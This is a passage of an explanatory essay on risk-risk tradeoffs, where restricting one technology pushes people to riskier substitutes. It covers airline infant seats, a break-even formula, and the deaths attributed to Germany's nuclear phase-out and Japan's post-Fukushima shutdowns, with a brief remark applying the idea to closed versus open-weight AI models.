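# When restricting a technology pushes people to riskier substitutes: from nuclear power to AI

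## When does restricting one thing push people to something worse?

Governments restrict harmful products and technologies by banning them, closing the plants that produce them, taxing them or requiring expensive safety equipment. But people who lose access usually still want what the product gave them, and some turn to a substitute. If the substitute is more dangerous, the restriction can increase total harm. Scholars of regulation call this a risk-risk tradeoff. They have argued about it over pesticides, food additives, car design and nuclear power, where fossil fuels partly replaced the output of closed reactors (Germany's phase-out is the best-known example). The same argument now comes up over artificial intelligence. If a government curbs the AI services with the most protection against misuse, their users may move to models with less.

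In the United States, a child under two can fly free on a parent's lap. In a survivable crash, a child held that way is more likely to die than one strapped into a safety seat. By the early 2000s, both the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and the American Academy of Pediatrics wanted a rule requiring the seats. But families would have to buy a ticket for the seat, and some might drive instead, which is more dangerous than flying on all but short trips. Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, estimated that the rule would prevent about 0.4 child deaths a year nationwide. Under their central assumptions, extra road deaths would cancel that gain if 5.4 percent of families switched to driving. They thought this threshold was unlikely to exceed 15 percent under any other assumptions.

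Nobody knows how many families would have switched, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) never imposed the rule. It told Congress in 1995 that diversion to the roads would cause a net 82 extra deaths per decade. The safety board replied that the FAA had overestimated how many families would drive. The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) put the average family's price increase at 45 percent and assumed that about 14 percent of families would drive. The estimate was 72 additional deaths over ten years, against perhaps one infant saved. The 14 percent is a judgment based on the share of travelers who already drive at each distance, and the FAA admitted that the effect of price on the choice between plane and car "is not well established". But the conclusion hardly depends on that figure, because on the FAA's other numbers, road deaths would still outnumber lives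 saved if only one family in 400 switched. That threshold is much lower than 5.4 percent, partly because flying had become so safe by 2011 that the agency expected the seats to save one infant a decade, where Newman and colleagues had expected four.

### Countervailing risks

Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from Graham and Wiener's *Risk versus Risk* (1995), a collection of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. The target risk is the danger a regulator sets out to reduce, and a countervailing risk is a danger that the regulator's action creates or increases. Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether the new harm is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

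| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Same people** | Risk offset: a ban on the sweetener cyclamate sends consumers to saccharin, which researchers then link to cancer too | Risk substitution: less chlorine in drinking water means less cancer and more infection |
| **Different people** | Risk transfer: stripping asbestos from a school protects the pupils and exposes the removal workers | Risk transformation: a reactor closes, its neighbors face less radiation risk, and people downwind of a coal plant breathe more smoke |

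The right-hand column and the bottom row help explain why regulators miss these effects. Esty, in *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996), a review of the book, picks out its observation that officials find it easy to disregard a harm that lands outside their mandate or on a scattered group with no voice in the decision. (The infant-seat dispute is an odd exception, since an aviation agency was the one counting road deaths.)

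"Risk substitution" in this scheme need not involve anyone switching products, as the chlorine example shows. Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), sort the cases by cause instead, and reserve "substitution effects" for a shift from one product or process to another. They also argue that risk tradeoff analysts look for the harmful side effects of regulation and ignore the beneficial ones, which biases their conclusions against regulating. Limits on carbon monoxide from cars, for example, also cut deaths from accidental and suicidal poisoning by exhaust. Wiener had already conceded part of this in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), writing that some claimed tradeoffs were "no doubt exaggerated" and that three decades of risk regulation had almost surely helped more than they hurt. Because it is easy to come up with a plausible story about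 a worse substitute, judging whether a restriction backfires requires estimating the size of each effect.

Risk compensation is different from substitution, although people often confuse them. In risk compensation, people continue the same activity but take less care because a protective measure makes them feel safer. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 by claiming that American car safety rules had led to more reckless driving. He recalls in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that his research assistant could find no net benefit from the rules. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefit of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it.

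*People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from a more recent experiment, in which testers, sometimes masked, asked pedestrians in Paris for directions in more than 4,500 encounters. Pedestrians stood 1 to 4 centimeters closer to a masked tester. Even when the researchers assumed a 15-centimeter effect and a mask that only halved the risk of infection, the shorter distance never canceled the protection. Compensation of this sort offsets part of a safety gain, but substitution has no such natural limit, because the person leaves the protected activity for another whose risk may be many times larger.

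### What people do instead

Someone who runs into a restriction has four options:

1. Stop, and go without.
2. Evade the restriction and keep using the thing.
3. Switch to a safer substitute.
4. Switch to a riskier substitute.

Most restrictions produce a mixture of responses. Some people evade the restriction, which can cause harm, as when banning a drug leads to violence among its suppliers. Others may switch to a safer substitute, a benefit that critics of regulation tend to forget.

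A restriction can also raise prices, which affects even people who never used the restricted thing. If a country closes power plants and electricity prices rise, every customer pays more, and some heat or cool their homes less. Going without heat in January may be harmful in a way that canceling a vacation flight is not. Higher prices can also keep people using older products. In 1992, a US appeals court faulted the government for failing to consider adequately whether a tighter fuel-economy standard would make large cars more expensive and so leave some drivers in old or small cars that protect them less.

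A much broader version of the price argument holds that any costly regulation kills people by making society poorer. Rascoff and Revesz cite a widely used estimate by Ralph Keeney of one death for every $7.25 million of regulatory cost, in 1980 dollars. Wiener treats this effect separately from countervailing risks. The distinction makes sense because, as Graham and Wiener had pointed out, the cost of any government policy could have this effect, whether or not the policy concerns safety.

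### The break-even formula

Whether a restriction backfires depends on how many people move and how much worse the substitute is. Suppose a restriction cuts the use of some product by *Q* units compared with the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the restriction. Each unit did expected harm *h*, so the restriction removes harm of *Qh*. A share *d* of the lost use moves to a substitute that does expected harm *k* per unit, and this adds *Qdk*. Total harm therefore changes by

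*Q*(*dk* − *h*)

The restriction does more harm than it prevents when *dk* is larger than *h*. Dividing both sides by *dh* turns this into

*k*/*h* > 1/*d*

Here *d* is the diversion share, *k*/*h* is the relative harm of the substitute, and the right-hand side, 1/*d*, is the break-even ratio. If all the lost use moves to the substitute, the ratio is 1, so the restriction backfires if the substitute is more harmful than the original. If half moves, the substitute must be more than twice as harmful for the restriction to backfire, and if a tenth moves, more than ten times as harmful. With several substitutes, *dk* becomes the sum of each one's share times its harm, and evasion can be counted as another substitute. People who stop add nothing to the sum unless going without harms them.

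(The infant-seat rule needs one adjustment. Its benefit would have come from families who kept flying, so the 5.4 percent is a share of all flying families and not of the lost trips.)

The formula is easiest to apply to electricity, because researchers have estimated deaths per terawatt-hour for each source. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* puts coal at 24.62 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly from air pollution. Its figure for nuclear power is about 0.028, which is 433 deaths from the Chernobyl accident and 2,314 from Fukushima divided by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that the world's reactors generated between 1965 and 2021. These figures make coal about 870 times as deadly as nuclear power, so closing reactors causes more deaths than it prevents if coal replaces more than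 about 0.12 percent of their output.

For closures that remove 100 terawatt-hours of nuclear output, and so avert 2.8 expected deaths, the sums come out like this:

| Share replaced by coal (*d*) | Break-even ratio (1/*d*) | Deaths from added coal | Net change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2,462 | +2,459 |
| 50% | 2 | 1,231 | +1,228 |
| 10% | 10 | 246 | +243 |
| 1% | 100 | 25 | +22 |
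| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2.5 | −0.4 |

The table assumes that the rest of the lost output is saved or replaced without causing any deaths. This is nearly true of wind and solar power, which cause about 0.04 and 0.02 deaths per terawatt-hour. Natural gas falls in between, at about 3 deaths per terawatt-hour. That is roughly a hundred times the rate for nuclear power, so the break-even share for gas is close to 1 percent.

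*Death rates per unit of electricity production* (Our World in Data, 2026) traces the coal figure to a 2007 paper by Markandya and Wilkinson, who studied European plants with good pollution controls. Our World in Data suspects that the true global rate is four to nine times higher. Some estimates of the Chernobyl toll are far above 433. Even if the toll were a hundred times that figure, coal would still be about 50 times as deadly as nuclear power, and the break-even share would be near 2 percent. For deaths from accidents and air pollution, the argument over a reactor closure therefore depends almost entirely on *d*, or what actually filled the gap.

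### Where the formula misleads

Harm often does not grow in proportion to use. The risk of highway driving roughly does, and the FAA estimates that a 500-mile interstate trip is about ten times as likely to produce an accident as a 50-mile one. But the risk of flying depends mainly on the number of flights and hardly at all on their length, so how driving compares with flying depends on the distance. In the calculations by Newman and colleagues, the threshold of 5.4 percent applies when each flight given up adds 300 miles of driving. At 200 miles the threshold rises to 13 percent, and below 135 miles driving is safer.

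The result also depends on who switches. Newman and colleagues assumed that parents traveling with a baby are careful, sober drivers with about 0.3 times the average risk per mile. If they had used the average driver's risk, the threshold would have dropped to about 1 percent. Because *h* and *k* should describe the people who switch, an average over all users can be badly wrong when a few users cause most of the harm.

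Rare disasters make death rates harder to estimate. Hydropower has caused 1.3 deaths per terawatt-hour, but almost all of those deaths came from the 1975 failure of China's Banqiao Dam, which killed about 171,000 people. Without Banqiao, the rate is 0.04. An analyst working in 1974 could not have estimated the higher rate from past deaths. For a young technology whose worst accident may still lie ahead, past deaths are a poor guide to either *h* or *k*.

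Both numbers also change over time. US airlines had 25 deaths per 100 million occupants from 1987 to 1994, but 0.3 in the four years before the FAA's 2011 paper. That drop made the seats less useful and a move to the roads relatively worse. Similarly, a grid that burns more coal in the year a reactor closes may run largely on wind a decade later. The calculation therefore has to be done year by year, with new values of *d* and *k*.

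### Closed and open-weight AI models

In AI, the restricted technology is usually a closed model, which users can reach only through a service run by its developer or a partner. That company can watch for misuse and, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes, patch a hazardous model or withdraw it. An open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are public, so anyone can download, run and alter the model, and can strip out its safeguards (the refusals, filters and other measures that limit harmful use). As *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses, a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release, so an open-weight substitute stays available whatever a government decides about the next model.

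## What replaced Germany's closed nuclear plants, and at what cost in lives?

At the start of 2011, 17 nuclear reactors supplied about a quarter of Germany's electricity. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had decided a decade earlier to phase them out, but in 2010 Angela Merkel's government allowed the newest ones to run until the 2030s. Within a week of the accident at Fukushima in Japan on March 11, 2011, Merkel ordered eight older reactors off the grid. That summer, parliament made those closures permanent and required the other nine reactors to shut by the end of 2022.

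| Final shutdown | Reactors | Capacity (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2011 (most off the grid since March) | Biblis A and B, Brunsbüttel, Isar 1, Krümmel, Neckarwestheim 1, Philippsburg 1, Unterweser | 8.4 |
| June 2015 | Grafenrheinfeld | 1.3 |
| December 2017 | Gundremmingen B | 1.3 |
| December 2019 | Philippsburg 2 | 1.4 |
| December 2021 | Brokdorf, Grohnde, Gundremmingen C | 4.1 |
| April 2023 | Isar 2, Emsland, Neckarwestheim 2 | 4.1 |

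These dates and capacities come from *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, 2026), a report by the advocacy group WePlanet and the Anthropocene Institute. The last three reactors ran a few months past the deadline because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused an energy crisis.

In March 2011, the German government removed nearly 5 percent of the country's generating capacity because of the Fukushima accident in Japan, although nothing had happened to Germany's own reactors. This comes close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event takes something away and researchers can measure what people use instead. A reactor that closes because it is unprofitable provides poor evidence about substitution, since whatever hurt its profits may also have changed how other plants ran.

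### What ran in place of the reactors

Any estimate of what replaced Germany's closed reactors needs a counterfactual, because nobody can observe the German grid of 2014 with all its reactors running. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) built theirs for each hour and each power plant in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*.

The researchers first compared the twelve months before March 15, 2011 with the twelve months after, matching hours in which Germany needed the same amount of electricity from non-renewable sources. After the closures, nuclear plants produced about 5 gigawatt-hours less in an average hour. Hard coal produced 2 to 3 more and gas about 2 more. Lignite, a softer and dirtier coal, produced about 1 more when demand was low.

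This method only works close to the event. Over the next few years coal became much cheaper, gas became more expensive until 2015, companies opened and closed dozens of fossil plants, and wind and solar power grew fast. Any of these changes could have affected how much coal Germany burned, even if no reactors had closed.

So the three economists used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on about 4.5 million hourly records from 2015 to 2017, the only years in their study with output data for individual plants. The model predicts each plant's output from the weather, the plant's fuel type and cost, the amount of cheaper capacity available, and the demand left over after wind and solar. They treated each border crossing of the grid as another power plant, counting imports into Germany as positive output and exports as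 negative output.

They then made two sets of predictions for every hour from 2010 to 2017. The first used actual conditions. For the second, they assumed that the closed reactors had kept running at an average of 80 percent of capacity, leaving less demand for the other plants to meet. The difference between the two sets is the estimated effect of the phase-out.

Closing reactors changes coal and gas output a lot because power markets use the cheapest plants first. Wind and solar cost almost nothing to run, so they produce whenever the weather allows. A reactor costs roughly $10 per megawatt-hour to operate. In 2010, lignite plants cost about $54, hard coal plants $65 and gas plants $78. With fewer reactors available, these more expensive plants have to run for more hours.

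| Source | Change caused by the phase-out (terawatt-hours a year, March 2011 to 2017) | Share of lost nuclear output |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | −53.2 | |
| Hard coal | +28.5 | 54% |
| Net imports | +10.2 | 19% |
| Gas | +8.3 | 16% |
| Lignite | +6.1 | 11% |
| Oil | +0.4 | 1% |

The diversion share for coal is therefore about 65 percent, several hundred times the break-even share of about 0.12 percent.

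On data held back from training, the algorithm explained 61 percent of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93 percent of the variation in their yearly averages, compared with 37 and 63 percent for an ordinary regression. Jarvis and colleagues warn that their approach is unreliable for a single plant in a single hour, and they could not calculate standard errors. Their counterfactual also has reactors producing 139 terawatt-hours a year, slightly more than the 135 they produced in 2010, when Brunsbüttel and Krümmel were already idle, so their estimate of the lost nuclear output may be a few terawatt-hours too high.

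The table omits renewables because the main estimate assumes the phase-out had no effect on them. Critics have focused on that assumption.

### From extra coal to extra deaths

To estimate deaths from the change in electricity generation, Jarvis and colleagues worked out how much more fuel each plant burned, then applied the emission rates in a European database of large plants. The phase-out added about 16,000 tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, 24,000 tonnes of nitrogen oxides and 600 tonnes of particles, roughly 12 percent more of each. They took the health damage per tonne from two European studies. One, published by the campaign Europe Beyond Coal, covers about 400 of the continent's largest coal plants. They assigned each German plant the damage rate of the nearest location with an estimate, on average 29 kilometers away.

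The result was 1,142 excess deaths a year. Hard coal accounted for 905 of them, lignite for 155, gas for 73 and oil for 9.

As a check, the paper also estimates the toll using air monitors near fossil plants. Based on how much pollution rises on days when a plant produces more, it estimates that the phase-out raised the concentration of fine particles around the plants by about 2 percent. A large European study had found that an extra 5 micrograms of these particles per cubic meter of air raises death rates by 7 percent. Applying rates like this to everyone living within 20 kilometers of a fossil plant gives 493 deaths a year.

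The paper describes the two results as "remarkably consistent", although one is more than twice the other. The lower figure counts only people within 20 kilometers of a fossil plant, about 7.5 percent of Germans. Fine particles can drift for hundreds of kilometers, so this leaves out most of the people who breathe the smoke. The higher figure is the paper's preferred estimate for this reason, and because it covers more pollutants.

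Even the higher figure omits some deaths, because it counts only emissions from plants in Germany, and a fifth of the replacement electricity came from imports. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020), a commentary on the study, lists Denmark, France and the Czech Republic as the main suppliers. French electricity is mostly nuclear, but the Czech Republic burns a lot of lignite.

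The estimate also agrees fairly well with the death rates in the previous section. It implies about 32 deaths per terawatt-hour of hard coal and 25 per terawatt-hour of lignite, compared with Our World in Data's 24.6 for coal. At Our World in Data's rate for nuclear power, generating the missing 53 terawatt-hours would have caused about 1.5 expected deaths a year.

*Burden of disease in Germany attributed to ambient particulate matter pollution* attributes 27,040 deaths in 2019 to fine particles from all sources, including traffic, heating and farming. An extra 1,142 would be about 4 percent of that. No doctor could identify these people, because the extra deaths result from a small increase in risk across millions of people.

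### Did renewables replace the reactors?

Germany's coal plants produced about 225 terawatt-hours in 2010 and 221 in 2017. Over the same years, wind, solar and hydropower grew from 61 to 157 terawatt-hours, an increase well above the 64 that nuclear power lost. One could reasonably conclude from these totals that renewables replaced the reactors and coal played no part. The Toulouse School of Economics attributes a similar view to environmental organizations, which regard the phase-out as a win on both counts.

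But the comparison with 2010 leaves out the effect the new wind and solar plants would have had if the reactors had stayed open. The grid would still have taken wind and solar power first, and that power would have displaced mostly coal. On the estimate above, hard coal plants would have produced about 90 terawatt-hours a year instead of 118, and people downwind would have breathed cleaner air. A coal plant that stays open does as much damage per ton burned as a new one, so closing reactors can do a lot of harm even if coal output stays flat.

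In 2014, Sigmar Gabriel, the minister responsible for Germany's energy transition, wrote to Sweden's prime minister that "we cannot simultaneously quit nuclear energy and coal-based power generation". Núñez-Mujica and colleagues quote the letter as a sign that the phase-out protected coal.

A better objection is that closing the reactors may have caused Germany to build wind and solar faster. If so, some of those 157 terawatt-hours would not have existed had the reactors stayed open. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* (2020) argues that the phase-out substantially accelerated investment after 2011, that this lowered the price of clean technology worldwide, and that the charge of higher emissions therefore "does not seem valid".

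Jarvis and colleagues tested the domestic part of that argument. Before Fukushima, Germany planned to get at least 30 percent of its electricity from renewables by 2020. After the phase-out decision, it raised the target to 35 percent, a difference of about 30 terawatt-hours a year. When they credited the phase-out with a steady buildup to that amount, their estimate of fossil generation fell by only about 5 terawatt-hours a year, and their estimate of the annual cost fell by about 15 percent. They consider 30 terawatt-hours an upper bound, partly because German wind and solar farms received a guaranteed price and so gained little when the closures pushed up the market price.

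To cancel out the extra coal, the phase-out would have had to cause a large part of Germany's renewable growth over those years, which seems unlikely because the subsidies predated Fukushima. An effect on worldwide solar prices is harder to rule out. Germany helped make solar panels cheap, but I know of no estimate that separates the effect of closing reactors from that of the subsidy program already running.

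### What the deaths and emissions cost

The phase-out had a net cost of $12.2 billion a year, according to the 2019 paper. The deaths account for $8.7 billion, at a little under $8 million per life. Climate damage adds $1.8 billion, from 36 million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide at $50 each. Running more expensive plants adds $1.6 billion, and illness adds $0.2 billion. The net figure includes a deduction of $0.2 billion for the nuclear accidents and waste that the closures avoided.

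The version that Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) published under the same title in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* gives a range of €3 to €8 billion. The earlier figure was about €10.8 billion at 2017 exchange rates, so even the top of the new range is a quarter lower. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022), a summary for general readers, mentions two differences in the newer analysis. It runs to 2019 instead of 2017, and its finding that coal and imports filled most of the gap allows for faster investment in renewables. In the earlier paper's test, that allowance alone lowered the total by $1.8 billion. The estimated rise in carbon dioxide also shrank, from 13 percent to what *Nuclear phase-out* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi 2025) reports as about 11 percent.

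These changes probably explain part of the drop, and different money values for the same harms could explain more. Deaths make up most of the cost in both versions, so the lower total may reflect fewer estimated deaths or a smaller value per life. The figure of 1,100 deaths a year is therefore specific to the 2019 version.

The cost of the deaths depends heavily on the value assigned to each life. The researchers used $7.9 million, an estimate specific to Germany. Using the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's figure of about $3 million, among the lowest the researchers had seen, cuts the cost from $8.7 billion to $3.3 billion.

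The climate cost is open to a different objection. German power plants belong to the European Union's emissions trading system, which caps the total emissions of the companies in it. If German coal plants need more permits, the price rises and someone else in Europe has to emit less. With a perfectly rigid cap, the phase-out would have added no carbon dioxide at all, and the $1.8 billion would disappear. In practice the cap was looser than that, because the market had a large surplus of permits for much of the 2010s and later rules cancel part of any surplus. Either way, the cap does not cover the sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and particles that cause most of the damage. (If a Polish coal plant closes because permits have become expensive, people in Poland do breathe cleaner air, which is a benefit that the German figures miss.)

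The components in the 2019 paper make it possible to see how much each objection matters:

| Change to the 2019 estimate | Net cost per year |
|---|---|
| None | $12.2 billion |
| The closures led to up to 30 terawatt-hours a year of extra renewable output | $10.4 billion |
| Extra carbon dioxide does no harm, because of the cap | $10.4 billion |
| Nuclear accidents and waste cost ten times as much | $10.4 billion |
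| The death toll comes from the air monitors | $8.2 billion |
| A life is worth $3 million | $6 to $7 billion |
| All five changes at once | about $1 billion |

The three identical figures are a coincidence. No single change comes close to eliminating the phase-out's net cost, and all five together still leave a small one. Someone who accepted all five could fairly say that the phase-out's monetary costs and benefits nearly balanced, but it would still have caused hundreds of deaths a year.

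The table covers only yearly costs. Keeping all 17 reactors open would also have required about $10 billion of investment, by one estimate that Jarvis and colleagues cite. The phase-out instead required extra fossil plants, which they estimate at $8 billion to $28 billion. On these figures, the phase-out's net effect on investment was between a one-time saving of $2 billion and a one-time cost of $18 billion.

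### How likely would an accident have to be?

Germany closed its reactors to avoid a disaster, but data on power output and air quality don't measure the benefit of avoiding one. Jarvis and colleagues handle this problem in two ways.

One way to estimate the benefit of the closures is to price the avoided nuclear risk per unit of electricity. Published estimates of the cost of accidents and waste range from €1 to €4 per megawatt-hour. At $3 per megawatt-hour, the closures were worth about $0.2 billion a year, and at an extreme $30, no more than $2 billion a year.

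The other is to ask what probability of an accident would make the phase-out break even. Suppose that, without the decision, Germany would have closed the same reactors ten years later, by 2032. The phase-out then costs $12 billion a year for 21 years, or about $250 billion. The highest estimate for the cost of Fukushima is about $750 billion. So the phase-out pays for itself if it removes a one-in-three chance of a Fukushima in Germany over those 21 years. (With the lowest estimate, $330 billion, the chance would have to be three in four.)

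The actual risk was much smaller. The economists' comparison comes from *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of past nuclear accidents by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette. The study estimates a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors. If they were as risky as the average, the chance of such an accident in Germany over 21 years would be 0.4 to 1 percent. The economists think German reactors were safer than average, which would make the chance even lower.

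At €3 billion a year, the bottom of the 2022 range, the required probability falls to about one in ten, which is still at least ten times the estimated risk.

The case for the phase-out is stronger when measured in money than in deaths. Fukushima was very expensive, mostly because of cleanup, compensation and evacuation, but Our World in Data attributes only 2,314 deaths to it. At 1,142 deaths a year, extra air pollution from the phase-out would kill about 24,000 people over 21 years. The phase-out would have to prevent about ten accidents as deadly as Fukushima to save that many lives.

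People often pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, which is why they buy insurance. Jarvis and colleagues accept that a government might reasonably close reactors for the same reason, but they think it would have to be extremely averse to risk. They find it more plausible that people notice the danger of a nuclear accident and overlook the danger of smoke. Some 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. The Toulouse School of Economics makes a similar point about transport. Road accidents kill more than 3,000 people a year in France, but a plane crash provokes more emotion, and politicians who want to win elections will respond to that.

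The closures cut operating profits at nuclear plants by about $1.6 billion a year, but the four companies that owned the reactors also owned many fossil plants, where profits rose. This gave the companies less reason to complain about the closures.

### After the last reactor

Coal power has shrunk a great deal since the years the economists studied. In 2024, the first full year without nuclear power, all fossil fuels together supplied about 37 percent of Germany's 488.5 terawatt-hours of electricity. That is roughly 182 terawatt-hours, less than coal alone produced in 2017. But hard coal and lignite still each supplied about 7 percent of the country's total energy in 2025, and the deadline for closing the last coal power plant is 2038.

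Two recent estimates of the deaths over a longer period differ widely. Núñez-Mujica and colleagues estimate about 24,500 premature deaths between 2011 and March 2026. They add up how far nuclear output fell below its 2010 level in each later year, which comes to about 1,100 terawatt-hours, and assume that coal replaced 98 percent of it until 2023, with a growing share for gas since then. This assumption excludes imports, which made up a fifth of the replacement in the plant-by-plant study. By 2024 the yearly shortfall was 133 terawatt-hours, nearly three-quarters of what German fossil plants produced. Had the reactors kept running, a good part of that output would probably have gone abroad instead of replacing German fossil power, so 24,500 is better read as an upper limit.

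*The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (2025) uses hourly generation data to estimate 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. The WePlanet report puts emissions at 950 million tonnes. The later count covers more years, which explains some of the gap, but most of it must come from how much coal each calculation attributes to the closures.

Loiacono and colleagues dispute that the damage continues. They compared Germany with a "synthetic" Germany, a weighted average of other European countries with nuclear power. They chose the weights so that this average matched Germany as closely as possible before the phase-out, in carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and in other characteristics. For about six years afterward, Germany's emissions fell more slowly than synthetic Germany's. The gap began to close in 2017 and was gone by 2023, which the researchers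 credit to stronger growth of renewables in Germany.

This is good evidence that Germany caught up with its neighbors. Whether it also shows that the phase-out stopped doing harm depends on whether Germany would have built the same wind and solar farms anyway, because the method measures everything that set Germany apart after 2011, including its subsidies for wind and solar. If it would have built them, then a Germany with reactors would have emitted less than its neighbors in 2023, and the phase-out was still doing harm. The hourly study assumes this and estimates that fossil fuels would have supplied 26.6 percent of German electricity with the reactors still running, compared with the 46.9 percent it reports for 2023.

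Trade also complicates the comparison, which works only if the phase-out did not affect emissions in the other countries. Germany replaced part of its lost output with imported electricity. If plants in the comparison countries burned more fuel to supply it, their emissions rose too, and the comparison understates the effect on Germany. An earlier study by Renuart and Li used the same method on data up to 2019 but counted carbon dioxide from all sources. It found an increase that did not fade.

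## What happened after nuclear shutdowns in Japan and the United States?

Japan lost more nuclear power than Germany did, and faster. Reactors supplied about 30 percent of its electricity before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and by May 2012 all of them had stopped. Power companies brought old coal, gas and oil plants back into service. Within four years, fossil fuels rose from 62 to 88 percent of generation, making up for most of nuclear power's lost share.

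But Japan also used less electricity. Two studies count people who died there because they heated or cooled their homes less, whereas the German estimates count people who died from breathing smoke.

### From electricity prices to deaths in the cold

*The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) traces the shutdown's effect on electricity prices, then on electricity use, then on deaths, using monthly data for Japan's 21 largest cities from 2007 to 2014.

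Households in each of Japan's ten electricity regions could buy from only one company, which needed government permission to raise its prices and had to justify any increase by its costs. Prices jumped when officials approved an increase, and the size of the jump depended largely on how much nuclear power the region had lost and what it burned instead. This made it easier for researchers to tell whether higher prices caused deaths than it would be in an ordinary market, where a cold winter can push up demand, prices and deaths all at once.

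| Region | Nuclear share in 2010 | Change in coal share by 2014 (points) | Change in oil share (points) | Change in gas share (points) | Price rise, January 2011 to December 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hokkaido | 44% | +20 | +20 | +1 | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | +3 | +12 | +26 | 29% |
| Tokyo | 28% | +7 | −3 | +23 | 38% |
| Chugoku | 3% | −3 | −4 | +6 | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | −12 | −8 | +18 | 14% |

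Reactors had supplied 43 percent of Shikoku's power, but prices there rose much less than in Hokkaido because Shikoku relied more on cheap coal and less on oil. Replacing reactors with coal therefore limited the price increase but exposed people to more air pollution.

Neidell and colleagues had data on household spending on electricity but not on use, so they inferred changes in use from spending and prices. If the price rises 10 percent and spending rises only 7 percent, people must be using about 3 percent less. The actual response was roughly this size and came after about two months, because households learn the price from the previous month's bill. In winter, a 10 percent price increase cut use by about 2.5 percent. The summer estimate was 1.8 percent, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The researchers suggest that people can cut back more easily in cold weather, by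 putting on a sweater or getting under a blanket.

Most Japanese homes use electric air conditioners for heating as well as cooling, so using less electricity in January usually means a colder home. To measure the effect on deaths, the researchers counted how many hours each city spent in each temperature range. Compared with an hour at 15 to 19°C, an extra hour below freezing raised the month's death rate by 0.028 percent, or about 0.7 percent for a full day. When electricity cost 10 percent more, each freezing hour raised the death rate by roughly another 0.01 percent. The extra deaths were mainly from heart and circulatory disease, which is consistent with how cold thickens the blood and narrows the vessels.

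The researchers did not find that higher prices made hours between 0 and 4°C more dangerous. They had expected this effect because those hours were about as deadly as freezing hours and five times as common. The result fits less well with the idea that people died because they had turned down the heating, which would probably have raised deaths at 2°C as well as at −1°C.

Cold killed an estimated 1,683 people a year in the 21 cities from 2011 to 2014. Neidell and colleagues attribute 320 of those yearly deaths to higher prices, or 1,280 over the four years. The cities hold 28 percent of Japan's population, and scaling up to the whole country gives more than 4,500 deaths over the same period.

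These totals are less certain than the effect on electricity use because they depend heavily on Sapporo, the one Hokkaido city in the sample. Sapporo has about 2,000 freezing hours a year, compared with 43 in the Tokyo region. It probably accounts for more than half of the estimated deaths, despite having only about 5 percent of the sample's population. Kerosene and gas stoves are also more common there than in most of Japan. Leaving out Hokkaido made the estimated effect of price on each freezing hour larger, so that effect does not depend on Sapporo.

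The researchers also attribute the whole price increase to the shutdown. Okinawa had no reactors and its prices still rose 14 percent, partly because oil was expensive in those years, so some of the increase elsewhere would have happened anyway. But they count only each year's price rise, 5.8 percent on average, not the total rise since 2011. That makes their estimate of the toll too low if the harm depends on how expensive electricity is rather than how recently its price rose.

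### Did higher prices kill more people than the accident?

The abstract of the first version of *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) concluded that the decision to stop nuclear production had, by raising prices, "contributed to more deaths than the accident itself". The abstract published in the *Journal of Health Economics* in 2021 omitted this comparison and described the findings as evidence of a health benefit of nuclear power that nobody had yet explored.

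The estimate was still 1,280 deaths in a 2020 summary that Neidell and colleagues wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and in the December 2022 revision of their paper. The revision's introduction still makes the comparison, but with a projected 130 deaths from radiation. Later in the paper, the researchers add an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation through March 2015.

Together, radiation and evacuation account for 1,362 deaths, slightly more than the 1,280 that the researchers estimated for the 21 cities. Higher prices killed more people than the accident only if the national figure of 4,500 is roughly right, and that figure assumes that the rest of Japan has the same weather as the big cities and responds to prices in the same way. The 2020 summary says this openly: the price deaths "likely" outnumber the others if one extrapolates to the entire country. The 2019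 abstract has no such condition. (Our World in Data attributes 2,314 deaths to Fukushima, which is still well below 4,500.)

The comparison also doesn't show whether the shutdown was a mistake, because stopping the reactors could only prevent deaths from later accidents, not from the one that had already happened. If higher prices caused 4,500 deaths over four years, the shutdown would have to prevent an accident as deadly as Fukushima every year or two to save as many people. Even if higher prices caused only a quarter as many deaths, it would have to prevent one every five to eight years.

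### Saving electricity in the summer heat

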